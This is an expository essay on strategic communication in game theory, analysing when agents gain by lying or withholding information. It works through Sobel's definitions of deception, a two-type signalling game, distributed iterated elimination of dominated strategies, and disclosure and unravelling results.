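# Lying and withholding information between agents: the incentives, and how to model them with iterated elimination

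## Why an agent may lie or keep quiet: the problem in one small game

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies agents who can talk before they act and who choose what to say based on their own payoffs. For example, a seller knows more about the goods than the buyer does, and a bargaining program has information about what its owner would accept that the other program lacks. Either could share something useful, but whether they do depends on how the other side would use it. A speaker who would rather not help can lie or withhold the information.

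The listener in such a situation often reasons by elimination. If she knows what the speaker wants, she can rule out the actions he would never take, and then rule out those of her own actions that only made sense as replies to them. *Distributed iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies* (Witzel, Apt and Zvesper, 2018) works out what players can eliminate in this way when they exchange true statements about their preferences, but leaves open why a player would make such statements. Even a game with two players and two actions each shows that a player often has reason not to make them.

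### Games, dominance and elimination

A strategic game consists of players, a set of strategies (possible courses of action) for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, adds the usual assumptions. The players choose simultaneously, and each is rational, meaning that he tries to maximize his own payoff. The game and everyone's rationality are also common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

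One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. It *weakly dominates* the other if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. A rational player will not use a strictly dominated strategy. Apt notes that whether the player must also avoid weakly dominated strategies is a subtler question.

Iterated elimination applies this over and over. The game below is modelled on an example in Apt's primer, with different payoffs. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's:

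| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **C** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

T strictly dominates B, and M strictly dominates R, so we eliminate B and R. T did not strictly dominate C at the start, because both gave the row player 2 against R. Once R is gone, T strictly dominates C, so we eliminate C too. The column player now faces only T, where M gives her 2 and L gives her 1, so we eliminate L, leaving T and M.

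Each round requires one more layer of knowledge. To discard C, the row player has to know that the column player is rational and will not play R. To discard L, the column player has to know that the row player knows this. Common knowledge of rationality provides as many layers as any game needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) states the general result that if players are rational and commonly believe each other to be, their choices survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies, and such players could choose any combination that survives.

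The choice between strict and weak dominance matters because, in a finite game, removing strictly dominated strategies gives the same result in any order, while removing weakly dominated ones can give different results. Apt gives a game in which the row player has T and B, and the column player has L, M and R, with L weakly dominating both M and R. If one removes R first, T then weakly dominates B, but if one removes M first, B then weakly dominates T, so the prediction can depend on the order the analyst chose.

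All of this assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, but often they don't. To model such cases, John Harsanyi, in papers from 1967–68, gave each player a *type*, which stands for his private information. Here a type is a set of preferences, and each player assigns a probability to each type the other might be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in this tradition a player who learns another's payoffs can also be certain which choices are rational for that other player. So a statement about preferences can help the listener predict what the speaker will do.

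### Lying, withholding and deceiving

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying from deceiving, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. In its model, a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver does not. They share a language in which, for every set of states, some message has the accepted meaning "the true state is in this set". The message is a lie if the true state is outside the set, and true if it is inside. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. These definitions do not depend on the sender's aims or the receiver's reaction.

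Many philosophers, from Augustine on, would object that a lie requires an intention to deceive. Sobel's definition counts irony as lying, which sounds odd, but some evidence supports him. Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. They asked people which stories contained lies. All three features affected the answers, but the speaker's belief mattered most, and the four stories most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false. Intention evidently matters somewhat in ordinary usage, but for analysing a game it helps to be able to identify a lie before asking what anyone hoped to gain by it.

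Deception concerns the beliefs that a message produces. Write μ(·|m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m. In Sobel's definition, m is deceptive when the true state is θ if there was another message n, one that would have left θ possible, such that

μ(·|m) = w · μ(·|n) + (1 − w) · ρ, with 0 ≤ w < 1,

where ρ is some belief that gives θ no chance at all. The beliefs after m are the beliefs after n, diluted with error. When there are only two states this reduces to something simple: the sender could have said something that would have made the receiver more confident of the truth.

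A lie doesn't always deceive. If every letter of recommendation exaggerates and every reader discounts accordingly, the letters contain lies but the readers still end up with accurate beliefs. A true statement can also deceive. Suppose a student who scored 12 on an exam tells an employer, "I scored at least 10." The employer had thought all scores from 0 to 50 equally likely. Taking the statement at face value, she now thinks all scores from 10 to 50 equally likely, so her average estimate rises from 25 to 30, further from 12 than before. The student has deceived her without lying, because he could have said "12". Psychologists call using true statements to deceive *paltering*.

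The student was also *withholding*, because he did not send a true message that he could have sent. Sobel mentions the label "lie of omission" for such statements but declines to use it, calling them true but not the whole truth.

The baseline in this definition is open to dispute. Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs with those another message would have produced, rather than with her earlier beliefs. If her earlier beliefs were the baseline, he argues, a message could count as deceptive without changing anyone's mind, and a sender might sometimes be unable to avoid deceiving. Sobel's baseline implies that silence can deceive, which some readers will resist. If the receiver draws no conclusion from silence, and the sender had a message that would have brought her closer to the truth, keeping quiet was deceptive. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, omissions can also deceive,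 but there must be a material effect on the consumer. Sobel treats that effect separately, as *damage*. A message damages the receiver if another message would have led her to a decision with a higher payoff for her.

Whether a speaker can lie or keep quiet depends on the rules for messages. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two families. In the first, which goes back to papers by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, information is verifiable, so agents can withhold it but cannot lie. Such messages are *provable*, meaning that a player can send one only if it is true, so the listener does not have to trust him. Crawford and Sobel pioneered the second family in 1982, with *cheap talk*, messages that do not directly affect payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked. A *truthfulness requirement*, under which players can send only true messages, rules out lies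 but still lets players keep quiet.

### The two-type game

Row chooses between actions U and D. Column chooses between L and R. Row is one of two types, named after the action he prefers, and only he knows which. Column thinks he is type U with probability p, and Row knows that she does. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Type U plays U** | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
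| **Type U plays D** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Type D plays U** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Type D plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Column wants to match Row by playing L against U and R against D, and she cares more about matching U than matching D. Each type of Row has a strictly dominant action. Type U gets 3 from action U rather than 2 from action D if Column plays L, and 1 rather than 0 if she plays R. For type D, action D is better by the same numbers.

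If Column knows Row's type, two rounds of strict elimination solve the game. If Row is type D, Column eliminates Row's action U, and then her own action L, because against D, L gives her 0 and R gives her 1. They play (D, R) and get 1 each. If Row is type U, the same reasoning leads to (U, L), where Row gets 3 and Column gets 2.

If she does not know his type, elimination stops on her side. She knows that each type will play its dominant action, but L is her best reply to one of them and R to the other, so neither of her own actions dominates. She has to go by the odds. L pays her 2p on average and R pays 1 − p, so she plays L when p is above 1/3 and R when it is below. (At exactly 1/3 she is indifferent.)

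The problem arises because both types of Row earn 2 more when Column plays L, whatever Row does. Row therefore wants Column to play L whichever type he is, but Column's best choice depends only on Row's type. In a pure coordination game, where the players' payoffs always rise and fall together, neither would gain by misleading the other.

Now let Row speak before they choose. Suppose for the moment that Column believes whatever Row claims about his type and draws no conclusion if he says nothing. Row's payoffs are then as follows, for one value of p on each side of the threshold:

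| | Tells the truth | Says nothing | Claims to be the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type D, p = 1/2** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Type D, p = 1/4** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Type U, p = 1/2** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Type U, p = 1/4** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Type D is tempted to withhold his type. If he admits it, Column plays R and D gets 1. If he says nothing, he gets 3 when p is above 1/3 and 1 when it is below, so silence never gives him less than the truth and sometimes gives him more. This is the pattern of weak dominance, and it is one reason to distinguish weak from strict dominance.

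He is also tempted to lie. If Column believes he is type U, she plays L, he still plays D, and he gets 3. Lying gets him 2 more than telling the truth at any value of p, but it gets him more than silence only when p is below 1/3, because above that Column would play L anyway.

Type U, by contrast, wants Column to know his type. At p = 1/4 she would otherwise play R, so a believable "I am type U" raises his payoff from 1 to 3. At p = 1/2 speaking doesn't change his payoff. His difficulty is that type D, if he lies, will say the same thing.

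When type D keeps quiet, he tells no lie, but he does deceive Column by Sobel's definitions, because he could have made her certain of his type and has left her unsure. At p = 1/2 his silence also damages her, since she plays L and gets 0, where the truth would have led her to play R and get 1. At p = 1/4 it does her no harm, because she plays R either way. Type U's silence would hurt her there, since she would play R and get 0 instead of 2. Averaged over both types, hearing the truth raises Column's expected payoff by 0.5 at either value of p, from 1 to 1.5 at p = 1/2 and from 0.75 to 1.25 at p = 1/4.

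These figures rest on a rather simple-minded Column. A more careful one would notice that type U has reason to speak up and might start to wonder about a Row who does not. She would also notice that both types would like to be taken for type U. Dropping the simplification changes the answers, so it pays to take the analysis of any such game in a fixed order:

1. **What do messages let the players rule out?** In the two-type game a single true statement of type settles everything. With more players, or with messages that reveal only part of someone's preferences, the result depends on who heard what and on who knows that they heard it.
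2. **Who gains by withholding?** This can be a problem even where nobody is able to lie, and the answer turns on how the listener reads silence.
3. **Who gains by lying?** A false claim is worth something only if the listener acts on it, so the analyst has to say why she would, given that she knows the speaker's incentives.
4. **What rule would change that?** With the simple-minded Column, a truthfulness requirement removes type D's entire gain at p = 1/4, where only a lie would have helped him. At p = 1/2 it removes nothing, because he can get his 3 by keeping quiet.

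## Computing what players can rule out after true messages

To tell whether a player gains by speaking, an analyst first needs to know how the others would act after each message he could send. Witzel and colleagues (*Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2012) give a procedure for working this out when every message is true. It takes a game, the groups in which players can talk, and the messages they have sent so far, and returns the set of strategies that each player cannot yet rule out.

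### What the players know and can say

The players start with less information than ordinary iterated elimination assumes. Each knows his own preferences and who can talk to whom, but nothing about the others' preferences. Each is rational only in the sense that he will not play a strategy he knows is strictly dominated. A player can send a true message about his own preferences to any group he belongs to. Everyone in the group hears it at the same moment, so it becomes common knowledge among them, and no one outside the group hears it. These rules are also common knowledge, and the players know only what follows from them.

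Players cannot pass on what others have told them. Witzel, Apt and Zvesper defend this restriction in *Strategy elimination in games with interaction structures*, an earlier and shorter version of the work. They argue that information about other people's preferences is hard to get, or that reports of it are not credible.

The list of groups is the *interaction structure*, written H. Groups can overlap. *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures* (2009), by the same researchers, introduced these structures in a setting where players broadcast true facts of any kind. It also considered players who know only the groups they belong to, but in the elimination model everybody knows the whole list.

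In a single message, player i tells a group g that he strictly prefers one of his own strategies to another if the others play one particular combination of strategies. To say that D is better for him than U whatever the others do, he has to send one such message for every combination they could play. The *communication state*, M, is the set of messages sent so far, including which group heard each one.

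The main example has three players. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A or B. The payoffs of players 1 and 2 depend only on each other's choices (player 1's comes first):

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 3's payoff depends on his own choice and player 2's:

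| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 3 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Player 3 plays B** | 1 | 0 |

If everyone knew all the payoffs, ordinary elimination would take three rounds. D strictly dominates U, so U is eliminated. Against D, player 2 gets 1 from R and 0 from L, so L is eliminated. Against R, player 3 gets 1 from A and 0 from B, so B is eliminated, leaving (D, R, A). But at the start of the model nobody knows anyone else's payoffs, so elimination stops after player 1 privately rules out U.

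### The elimination procedure

Given H and M, the calculation has three steps.

1. Take each group, and also each overlap between groups, and eliminate using only the messages that all its members have heard. In each round, remove a member's strategy if those messages imply that another of his surviving strategies is strictly better against every surviving combination of the others' strategies. Leave the strategies of non-members alone. Write T(g, M) for one round of this in group g, and T∞(g, M) for what remains when further rounds change nothing.
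2. For each player, intersect the results from all the groups and overlaps he belongs to, so that anything eliminated in one of them stays out.
3. Let each player go through his own strategies once more, using all of his own preferences, including those he has told nobody.

In symbols, what is left for player i is

G(H, M)ᵢ = ( Tᵢ ( ⋂ T∞(g, M) ) )ᵢ,

where the intersection runs over all the groups and overlaps that contain i, and Tᵢ is the last private round. G(H), without the M, is the outcome when the players have told every group everything they can.

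Elimination has to be run separately for each overlap between groups, because some conclusions follow only from combining messages sent to different groups. Suppose player 1 tells players 2 and 3 that, if player 2 plays L, he prefers X to Y, and tells players 2 and 4 that in that case he prefers Y to Z. Together the messages imply that he prefers X to Z if player 2 plays L, but only players 1 and 2 know both messages. In an example by Witzel and colleagues, one more message, about what player 1 prefers if player 2 plays R, lets player 2 rule out Z. She can then eliminate L, which benefits her only if player 1 plays Z.

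The private round covers a player who learns different things in different groups. In another of their examples, player 1 talks with player 2 and with player 3 separately. He wants to play U if player 2 plays L and player 3 plays l, and D otherwise. Player 2 tells him that she always prefers L, and player 3 tells him that he always prefers l. Neither knows what the other said, so neither group can jointly rule out D, but player 1 heard both messages and can rule it out by himself. Either message alone would not have changed his options, so the value of a message can depend entirely on what someone else has said.

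*Knowledge and Games*, Witzel's doctoral thesis (2009), gives an algorithm that lets each player work out his own part from the messages he has received, without a central computer. This is possible because elimination inside a group uses only messages that every member heard. In a trial run on the three-player game, player 1 works out that player 2 can drop L before player 2 works it out herself. In the model, players therefore count as knowing everything they could deduce from what they have heard, whether or not they have deduced it yet.

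### One conversation or three

If the three players form a single group and tell each other everything, they reach (D, R, A), as in ordinary elimination. Now suppose that they can talk only in pairs, and that each pair shares everything it can. The pairs then reach these conclusions:

| Group | What its members can jointly rule out |
|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | U and L |
| Players 1 and 3 | U |
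| Players 2 and 3 | nothing |

Player 1 is left with D and player 2 with R, but player 3 is left with both A and B.

Player 3 has now heard both other players' preferences from the players themselves. He can drop B only once he can rule out L, and player 2 will drop L only if she knows that player 1 won't play U. She knows this because player 1 told her, but player 3 wasn't there when he did, so as far as player 3 knows, player 1 may have told her nothing.

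Witzel notes that player 2 can deduce that player 3 would drop B if he knew she had dropped L. But she can't tell him that she has, because the rules allow messages only about one's own preferences. Player 3 also can't infer that player 1 has told her, because the model gives players no reasons for speaking.

### What the outcome means

The procedure only keeps track of which strategies have been eliminated. Theorem 4.9, the main result of Witzel and colleagues, connects this to knowledge by showing that a strategy is missing from G(H, M) exactly when the player who owns it knows that it is dominated.

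To make this precise, they describe a possible state of the world by everyone's preferences together with all the messages sent. A player cannot tell two states apart if his own preferences and the messages he received are the same in both. He knows whatever is true in every state that he cannot tell apart from the actual one. They then define "known to be dominated" in rounds:

- In the first round, player i knows that some alternative is strictly better than s against everything the others could do.
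- In each later round, player i knows of an alternative such that, for every combination of the others' strategies, either the alternative is strictly better than s or the combination contains a strategy that its owner knew to be dominated by the round before.

Player 3 can't satisfy the last part of this definition when the players talk in pairs. He doesn't know that player 2 knows that L is dominated, so the combinations containing L still count against A.

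The proof relies on an unusual property of the model. For statements without negation, if a group has common knowledge that "p or q" is true, it has common knowledge of p or common knowledge of q. This is false in ordinary life, where anyone can know that a coin landed heads or tails without knowing which. It holds in the model because players start with no information about each other and receive it only as separate, definite facts. In the two-type game, however, Column knows from the start that Row is type U or type D. A single true message about what he prefers if she plays L would therefore reveal his type, whereas the procedure would require a second message covering R. The model needs some adapting to apply to games with types.

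Theorem 3.2 shows that every strategy that survives ordinary elimination also survives in G(H), whatever the groups are. Restricting communication therefore never lets players eliminate more than they could if everyone knew all the preferences. The earlier version of the paper has a more general result, that enlarging the groups never brings back an eliminated strategy, and neither does sending more messages.

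### Why the dominance must be strict

Both theorems require a notion of dominance that is *monotonic*, meaning that a dominated strategy stays dominated when the other players have fewer strategies left. Strict dominance has this property if we compare each strategy with all the player's original strategies, which Witzel and colleagues call the *global* version. If D beats U against four combinations of the other players' strategies, it beats U against any two of them. The *local* version, which compares a strategy only with those that survive, is not monotonic, because the dominating strategy might have been eliminated. But Witzel and colleagues prove that both versions lead to the same outcome in the finite games they study, so the theorems hold for either.

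Weak dominance is not monotonic in either version. It requires the better strategy to do strictly better somewhere, and further eliminations can remove the only place where it did. Suppose player 1 has two strategies with these payoffs, player 2 always strictly prefers L, and player 3 always strictly prefers l:

| | L, l | R, l | L, r | R, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Y** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

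If all three players talk together, they eliminate both R and r in the first round. X and Y then tie, so both survive. Suppose player 1 instead talks with each of the others separately. He and player 2 first eliminate only R. This leaves (L, l), where X and Y tie, and (L, r), where Y is better, so Y weakly dominates X and they eliminate X. He and player 3 first eliminate only r, after which X weakly dominates Y and they eliminate Y. When we intersect the two results, player 1 has no strategies left, which makes no sense. It also contradicts Theorem 3.2, because less communication has eliminated more than ordinary elimination did.

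The link to knowledge also fails for weak dominance. A player can know that a strategy is weakly dominated only if they know that a case where the alternative does strictly better is still possible, and the next message might rule that case out. The proof of Theorem 4.9 has to exclude knowledge that a later message can overturn.

### Elimination as a conversation

An older approach, in van Benthem's *Rational Dynamics and Epistemic Logic in Games* (2007), connects elimination with communication by treating the elimination process itself as a series of public announcements. In his model the players know all the payoffs and are uncertain only about what the others will do. Each possible world is a combination of actions, and in it each player knows his own action but not the others'. When someone truthfully announces a statement to everybody, the players rule out all the worlds where it is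 false.

Players repeatedly announce what van Benthem calls *Weak Rationality*. Each player says that, for every other action he could take, he considers it possible that his present one is at least as good. A player can always tell whether this is true of him. It is false exactly when his action is strictly dominated, so the first announcement removes the strictly dominated actions. Other actions may be strictly dominated in the smaller model that remains, and repeating the announcement removes those. In an example with three actions per player, the announcements reduce nine worlds to six, then four, two and one. Van Benthem proves that in finite games the announcements stop changing the model exactly when only the strategies that survive iterated strict elimination are left.

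Van Benthem compares the players' exchange to the puzzle of the muddy children, who can see each other's foreheads but not their own. After their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, they keep truthfully answering that they don't know whether they are muddy, until some of them can work it out. The children talk out loud, but van Benthem thinks of the players' exchange as a "virtual conversation" in each player's head. He also notes that the players could finish at once by telling each other their chosen actions, but he sets this aside as uninteresting. It becomes interesting when a player might misreport his choice.

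Apt and Zvesper, in *Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, extend the result to infinite games and to other notions of optimality. They state that there is "no strategic element" in the announcements, because players cannot deviate from the protocol. Their theorem about announcements of rationality also covers the global version of weak dominance. The condition they impose is not monotonicity, although Witzel and colleagues describe the result as limited to monotonic notions. Weak dominance is not a problem here because everyone hears every announcement, so all players make the same eliminations in the same order. With private groups, different players make different eliminations, and the results can conflict if the dominance notion is non-monotonic.

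### What the model leaves out

Witzel and colleagues acknowledge that none of this covers lies, why players communicate, or which true messages would serve them best. They give some reasons for leaving these matters out, and they suggest future work on whether players should send information, even when it has to be true.

One reason to leave out lies at first is that a listener can't conclude anything for certain from a message that might be false. Modeling lies therefore requires further assumptions, such as probabilities over statements and their meanings, and should wait until the truthful case is understood. This order is sensible, because we can't say what a lie is worth without knowing what the listener would do if she believed it. But it doesn't justify leaving out withholding, because every message is conclusive when messages must be true.

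They also argue that communication need not be deliberate. People learn about each other's preferences by watching what they do, and behaviour is harder to fake than words. The earlier version of the paper mentions colleagues who have lunch together. The argument works when players can't control what others see, because then they don't choose M and the analyst needs only G(H, M). But a player can still gain by faking his behaviour, even if doing so is laborious. At p = 1/4, type D in the two-type game earns 2 more when Column takes him for type U, so he would put on an act that reduced his payoff by less than 2.

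The paper itself calls it "more problematic" to treat communication as non-deliberate when artificial agents exchange messages, so this defence may not work for them. It suggests that we can instead read the omission as a limit on the players' reasoning. This fits poorly with the rest of the model, in which players carry out eliminations of any length and track what each knows about what the others know. A player capable of this can surely notice that he gets 3 by keeping quiet and 1 by speaking.

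Their doubt seems right, and Witzel's thesis shows why. He describes an agent's program as a loop of communication statements followed by tests of which strategies the agent can now eliminate. He doesn't discuss the rest of the program because he isn't examining why the agent communicates. But whoever writes such a program has to decide what it sends and when. If one organisation runs all the agents and they share a goal, it can have them send everything, and the model describes them well. If the agents belong to different owners, each owner has to make the choice that the theory omits, and an owner in type D's position would tell his agent to send nothing.

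### From surviving strategies to payoffs

The model is still useful for studying that choice. We can compute G(H, M) for every communication state, find the payoffs that remain possible, and compare them from each sender's point of view.

For the three-player game with a single group, each player has four true messages available, one for each combination of the others' strategies. That makes 12 messages and 2¹² = 4,096 communication states. They lead to only three outcomes:

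| Messages sent | Strategies left | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all four of player 1's | D; L or R; A or B | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| All four of player 1's, but not both of player 2's messages about D | D; R; A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| All six of these | D; R; A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The other six messages make no difference. Once U is ruled out, player 2's preferences if player 1 plays U no longer matter, and nobody needs to know player 3's preferences. Finding the messages that matter before listing states therefore saves work, especially with more groups. If the same three players talk in pairs, each message can go to two groups, and the number of states rises to 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

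The table also shows how much motive matters in the paper's example. Player 1 gets 1 whether he speaks or not, so his four messages help only the others. Player 2 gets 1 once player 1 has spoken, so her own messages then help only player 3. Player 3 has the most to gain from the conversation but has nothing useful to tell the others. Players 1 and 2 would both keep quiet if speaking lowered their payoffs even slightly.

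Senders' payoffs usually depend on how the listeners use what they say, though not in this game. When they do, the surviving strategies may not determine which state a sender prefers. They do for type D in the two-type game, who gets 1 from the truth and 1 or 3 from silence, but they wouldn't if the truth gave him 2. A sender who looks at the worst case would then speak, since 2 is better than 1, while one who hopes for the best would keep quiet. One who thinks Column will play L with probability q expects 1 + 2q from silence, and would keep quiet only if q is above 1/2. The model doesn't specify which of these rules to use. The last rule also needs numerical payoffs, whereas the model uses only each player's ranking of outcomes.

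An analyst who knows the whole game can fill in the table, but at the start of the model player 1 knows only his own preferences. He doesn't know what player 2 wants, so he can't predict that she will drop L when she hears from him. To choose his messages based on their likely effects, he would need beliefs about the others' preferences, which the model doesn't give him.

The procedure also assumes that listeners, like the simple-minded Column, learn nothing from messages that nobody sends.

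## Making silence a choice when statements can be proved

A listener who knows that the speaker could have spoken can ask why he didn't. To let Column reason this way, we add Row's choice of message to the two-type game as a separate move. We then eliminate messages and actions together in this *extended game*. Suppose for now that Row can make only statements about his type that he can prove, so he can withhold his type but can't lie about it.

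### The elimination, round by round

Play has three stages:

1. Row learns his type.
2. Row either proves his type or says nothing. Only type U can prove that he is type U, and only type D can prove that he is type D.
3. Column sees the proof or the silence, and then both players choose their actions simultaneously, as before.

Messages don't affect payoffs, which still depend only on Row's type and the two actions. A plan for Row gives each type a message and an action. A plan for Column gives a reply to each of the three things she might see (proof of U, proof of D and silence), so she has 2³ = 8 plans.

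In the first round, each type drops his dominated action, whatever message he has sent.

In the second round, Column plays L after proof of U and R after proof of D, just as when she knows Row's type. Silence could come from either type, so both L and R remain possible replies to it.

In the third round, Row compares his messages. He knows how Column will answer a proof but not how she will answer silence, so his payoffs are:

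| | Proves his type | Silent, Column replies L | Silent, Column replies R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type U** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Type D** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Type U never loses by proving his type, and he gains 2 if Column would have answered silence with R. Proof therefore weakly dominates silence for him, and he drops silence. Type D never loses by staying silent and gains 2 if Column answers silence with L, so silence weakly dominates proof for him and he drops proof.

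In the fourth round, Column concludes that only type D would say nothing, and she answers silence with R. Type D gets 1, the same as if he had spoken.

At p = 1/2, type D gained 2 by keeping quiet with the simple-minded Column. That gain disappears once Column considers who would want to be silent. She then gets the same payoff as with full information, which averages 1.5 at p = 1/2. The four rounds of elimination used only the order of the payoffs, not their sizes or p, so the result holds even if Column starts out almost certain that Row is type U.

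In the second round, a plan that answers proof of U with R is only weakly dominated in the extended game as a whole, because it does Column no harm if Row never sends the proof. Once Column has the proof, the plan is strictly worse. Game theorists therefore often compare plans at each point in the play. *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023) shows that iterated elimination by weak dominance, applied at each point in this way, yields the same strategies as *prudent rationalizability*, a procedure due to Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. In that procedure, each player gives some probability to everything the others might still do.

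Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, apply prudent rationalizability to a seller and a buyer, in a game they designed for a laboratory experiment. The seller knows the quality of a good, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and wants to sell as many units as possible. The buyer does best by buying as many units as the quality level. The seller can name any set of levels that includes the true one, so naming all four amounts to silence. The buyer's possible responses to that message shrink as follows:

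| Level of reasoning | Units the buyer might buy after hearing "1, 2, 3 or 4" |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 or 2 |
| 7 and higher | 1 |

A seller with quality 4 proves it, because any vaguer message risks a smaller sale. The buyer then knows that a vague message doesn't come from quality 4, so a seller with quality 3 has a reason to rule out anything lower. The same reasoning then applies to each lower quality in turn. Grossman and Milgrom each described this process, called *unravelling*, in 1981. It ends with the buyer reading every message as coming from the worst seller who could have sent it.

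With only two quality levels, the buyer reaches that conclusion at level 3. The two-type game takes one more round because Row also has an action to eliminate. The buyer's scepticism comes "for free", as Li and Schipper put it, because a cautious buyer considers the worst quality that a message allows possible until reasoning about the seller rules it out.

### Why strict dominance stops short

If we allow only strict dominance, the elimination fails in the third round. If Column answers silence with L, type U gets 3, which is no worse than what he gets from proof, so strict dominance doesn't eliminate silence for him.

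This matters when p is above 1/3. Suppose both types stay silent, and Column plays L after silence or proof of U and R after proof of D. Type U gets 3 whether or not he proves his type. Type D gets 3 by staying silent and would get 1 by proving his type. Column learns nothing from the silence, so L is still her best choice. Nobody can gain by changing only their own plan, so universal silence is a *Nash equilibrium*. Apt states that eliminating strictly dominated strategies never removes a Nash equilibrium, so further rounds of strict elimination can't exclude it. At p = 1/2, Column gets a payoff of 1 in this equilibrium instead of 1.5.

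Type U doesn't always have to be silent for this to work. If he stays silent with probability s, Column still answers silence with L as long as 2ps is at least 1 − p. At p = 1/2, type D can hide as long as type U is silent at least half the time. If p were below 1/3 and both types always stayed silent, Column would answer with R, and type U would then speak up.

This problem arises because Column has only two actions. Once she puts the probability of type U above 1/3, making her more certain doesn't change what she does, so type U gains nothing from it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) cites earlier findings that discreteness can prevent full unravelling and let the sender withhold information. In *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, Wu (2022) shows that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the sender can prove any true statement, his preferences are monotonic,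 and the receiver has diminishing marginal utility. A buyer who can adjust her purchase in small steps fits these conditions better than Column does.

Weak dominance rules out universal silence by assuming that type U is cautious. If he thinks there is even a tiny chance that Column will answer silence with R, he does strictly better by offering proof. Caution is reasonable to assume of someone who can protect himself without giving anything up, but it is an extra assumption, and it has a drawback.

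### The price of weak dominance

One drawback is that the order of elimination can matter. In the game from Apt in which L weakly dominates both M and R, the column player gets 1 if we remove R first and 0 if we remove M first. In the two-type game, the order affects what type D might say but not his payoff. If we remove only type U's silence in the third round, Column then already answers silence with R, so type D gets 1 whether he speaks or not, and both of his messages survive.

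The usual remedy is to fix the order of elimination by convention, as prudent rationalizability does by removing everything it can at each level. But a convention doesn't explain why players would reason in that order, and Apt points out that in some games it is better not to remove all weakly dominated strategies at once.

The other drawback concerns knowledge. Type D dropped disclosure in the third round because Column might have answered silence with L, but she dropped that reply in the fourth. If type D follows the argument to the end, he knows that she will answer with R, so he no longer has any reason to avoid disclosure. Hillas and Samet (2014), in *Weak Dominance*, identify the general problem, which is that weak dominance isn't monotonic, so the reason for an early elimination can disappear later. They show that common knowledge that players avoid dominated strategies justifies iterated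 elimination when the dominance is strict, but not when it is weak. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, had already shown that common knowledge that players avoid weakly dominated strategies isn't equivalent to eliminating them iteratively.

Hillas and Samet work out what such common knowledge does imply. Their procedure, which goes back to Stalnaker, removes *flaws* instead of whole strategies. A flaw is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which one player uses a dominated strategy and does strictly worse than they would have with the dominating one. For example, "type U is silent and Column answers silence with R" is a flaw, but "type U is silent and Column answers with L" isn't. The order in which flaws are removed doesn't affect the result.

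However, it doesn't produce unravelling. A Nash equilibrium is never a flaw, because no player could have done strictly better with another strategy, so universal silence at p = 1/2 survives. Column can know that type U avoids weakly dominated strategies and still hear nothing from him, provided he knows she will answer silence with L.

*Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) offers a better foundation for the four rounds. It starts from a puzzle of Samuelson's. A cautious player should give some probability to everything the other player might do, but a player who thinks the other is rational should give no probability to irrational choices. Type D faces this conflict at the end of the elimination, when caution requires him to allow that Column might answer silence with L, even though he expects that a rational Column won't.

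Brandenburger and colleagues solve this by letting a player rank his hypotheses. Type D's first hypothesis is that Column answers with R. His second, which he considers infinitely less likely but not impossible, is that she answers with L. His two messages give him the same payoff under the first hypothesis, so he chooses by the second, under which silence is better. Brandenburger and colleagues say that a player *assumes* something if he considers it infinitely more likely than its opposite. They prove that if the model includes every possible belief of this kind, m levels of assuming that the other is rational correspond exactly to m + 1 rounds of weak elimination.

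This supports the elimination in a game that needs only a few rounds. Under certain conditions, however, no players can satisfy the full infinite sequence of assumptions in a model that includes every possible belief. Players can satisfy it in a smaller model, but their strategies may then come from any *self-admissible set* (Brandenburger and colleagues' term), and universal silence at p = 1/2 forms such a set. Predicting disclosure at p = 1/2 therefore requires assumptions about what the players consider possible, as well as about their rationality.

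### Full disclosure with several players

The two-type game has one speaker. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) studies when full disclosure is an equilibrium in a much larger class of games, in which every player may have private information. All players simultaneously make public statements backed by evidence, then play the game.

The analysis starts by asking which types would like to pass for which others. Suppose that everyone normally discloses. Write v(s|t) for what a player of type t expects if the others take him for type s and he makes the best of their mistake. Type t *wants to masquerade* as type s if

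v(s|t) > v(t|t).

We can draw this as an arrow from t to s. In the two-type game, v(U|D) = 3 and v(D|D) = 1, so there is an arrow from D to U. There is no arrow from U to D, because type U gets 3 when Column knows his type and 1 when she takes him for type D.

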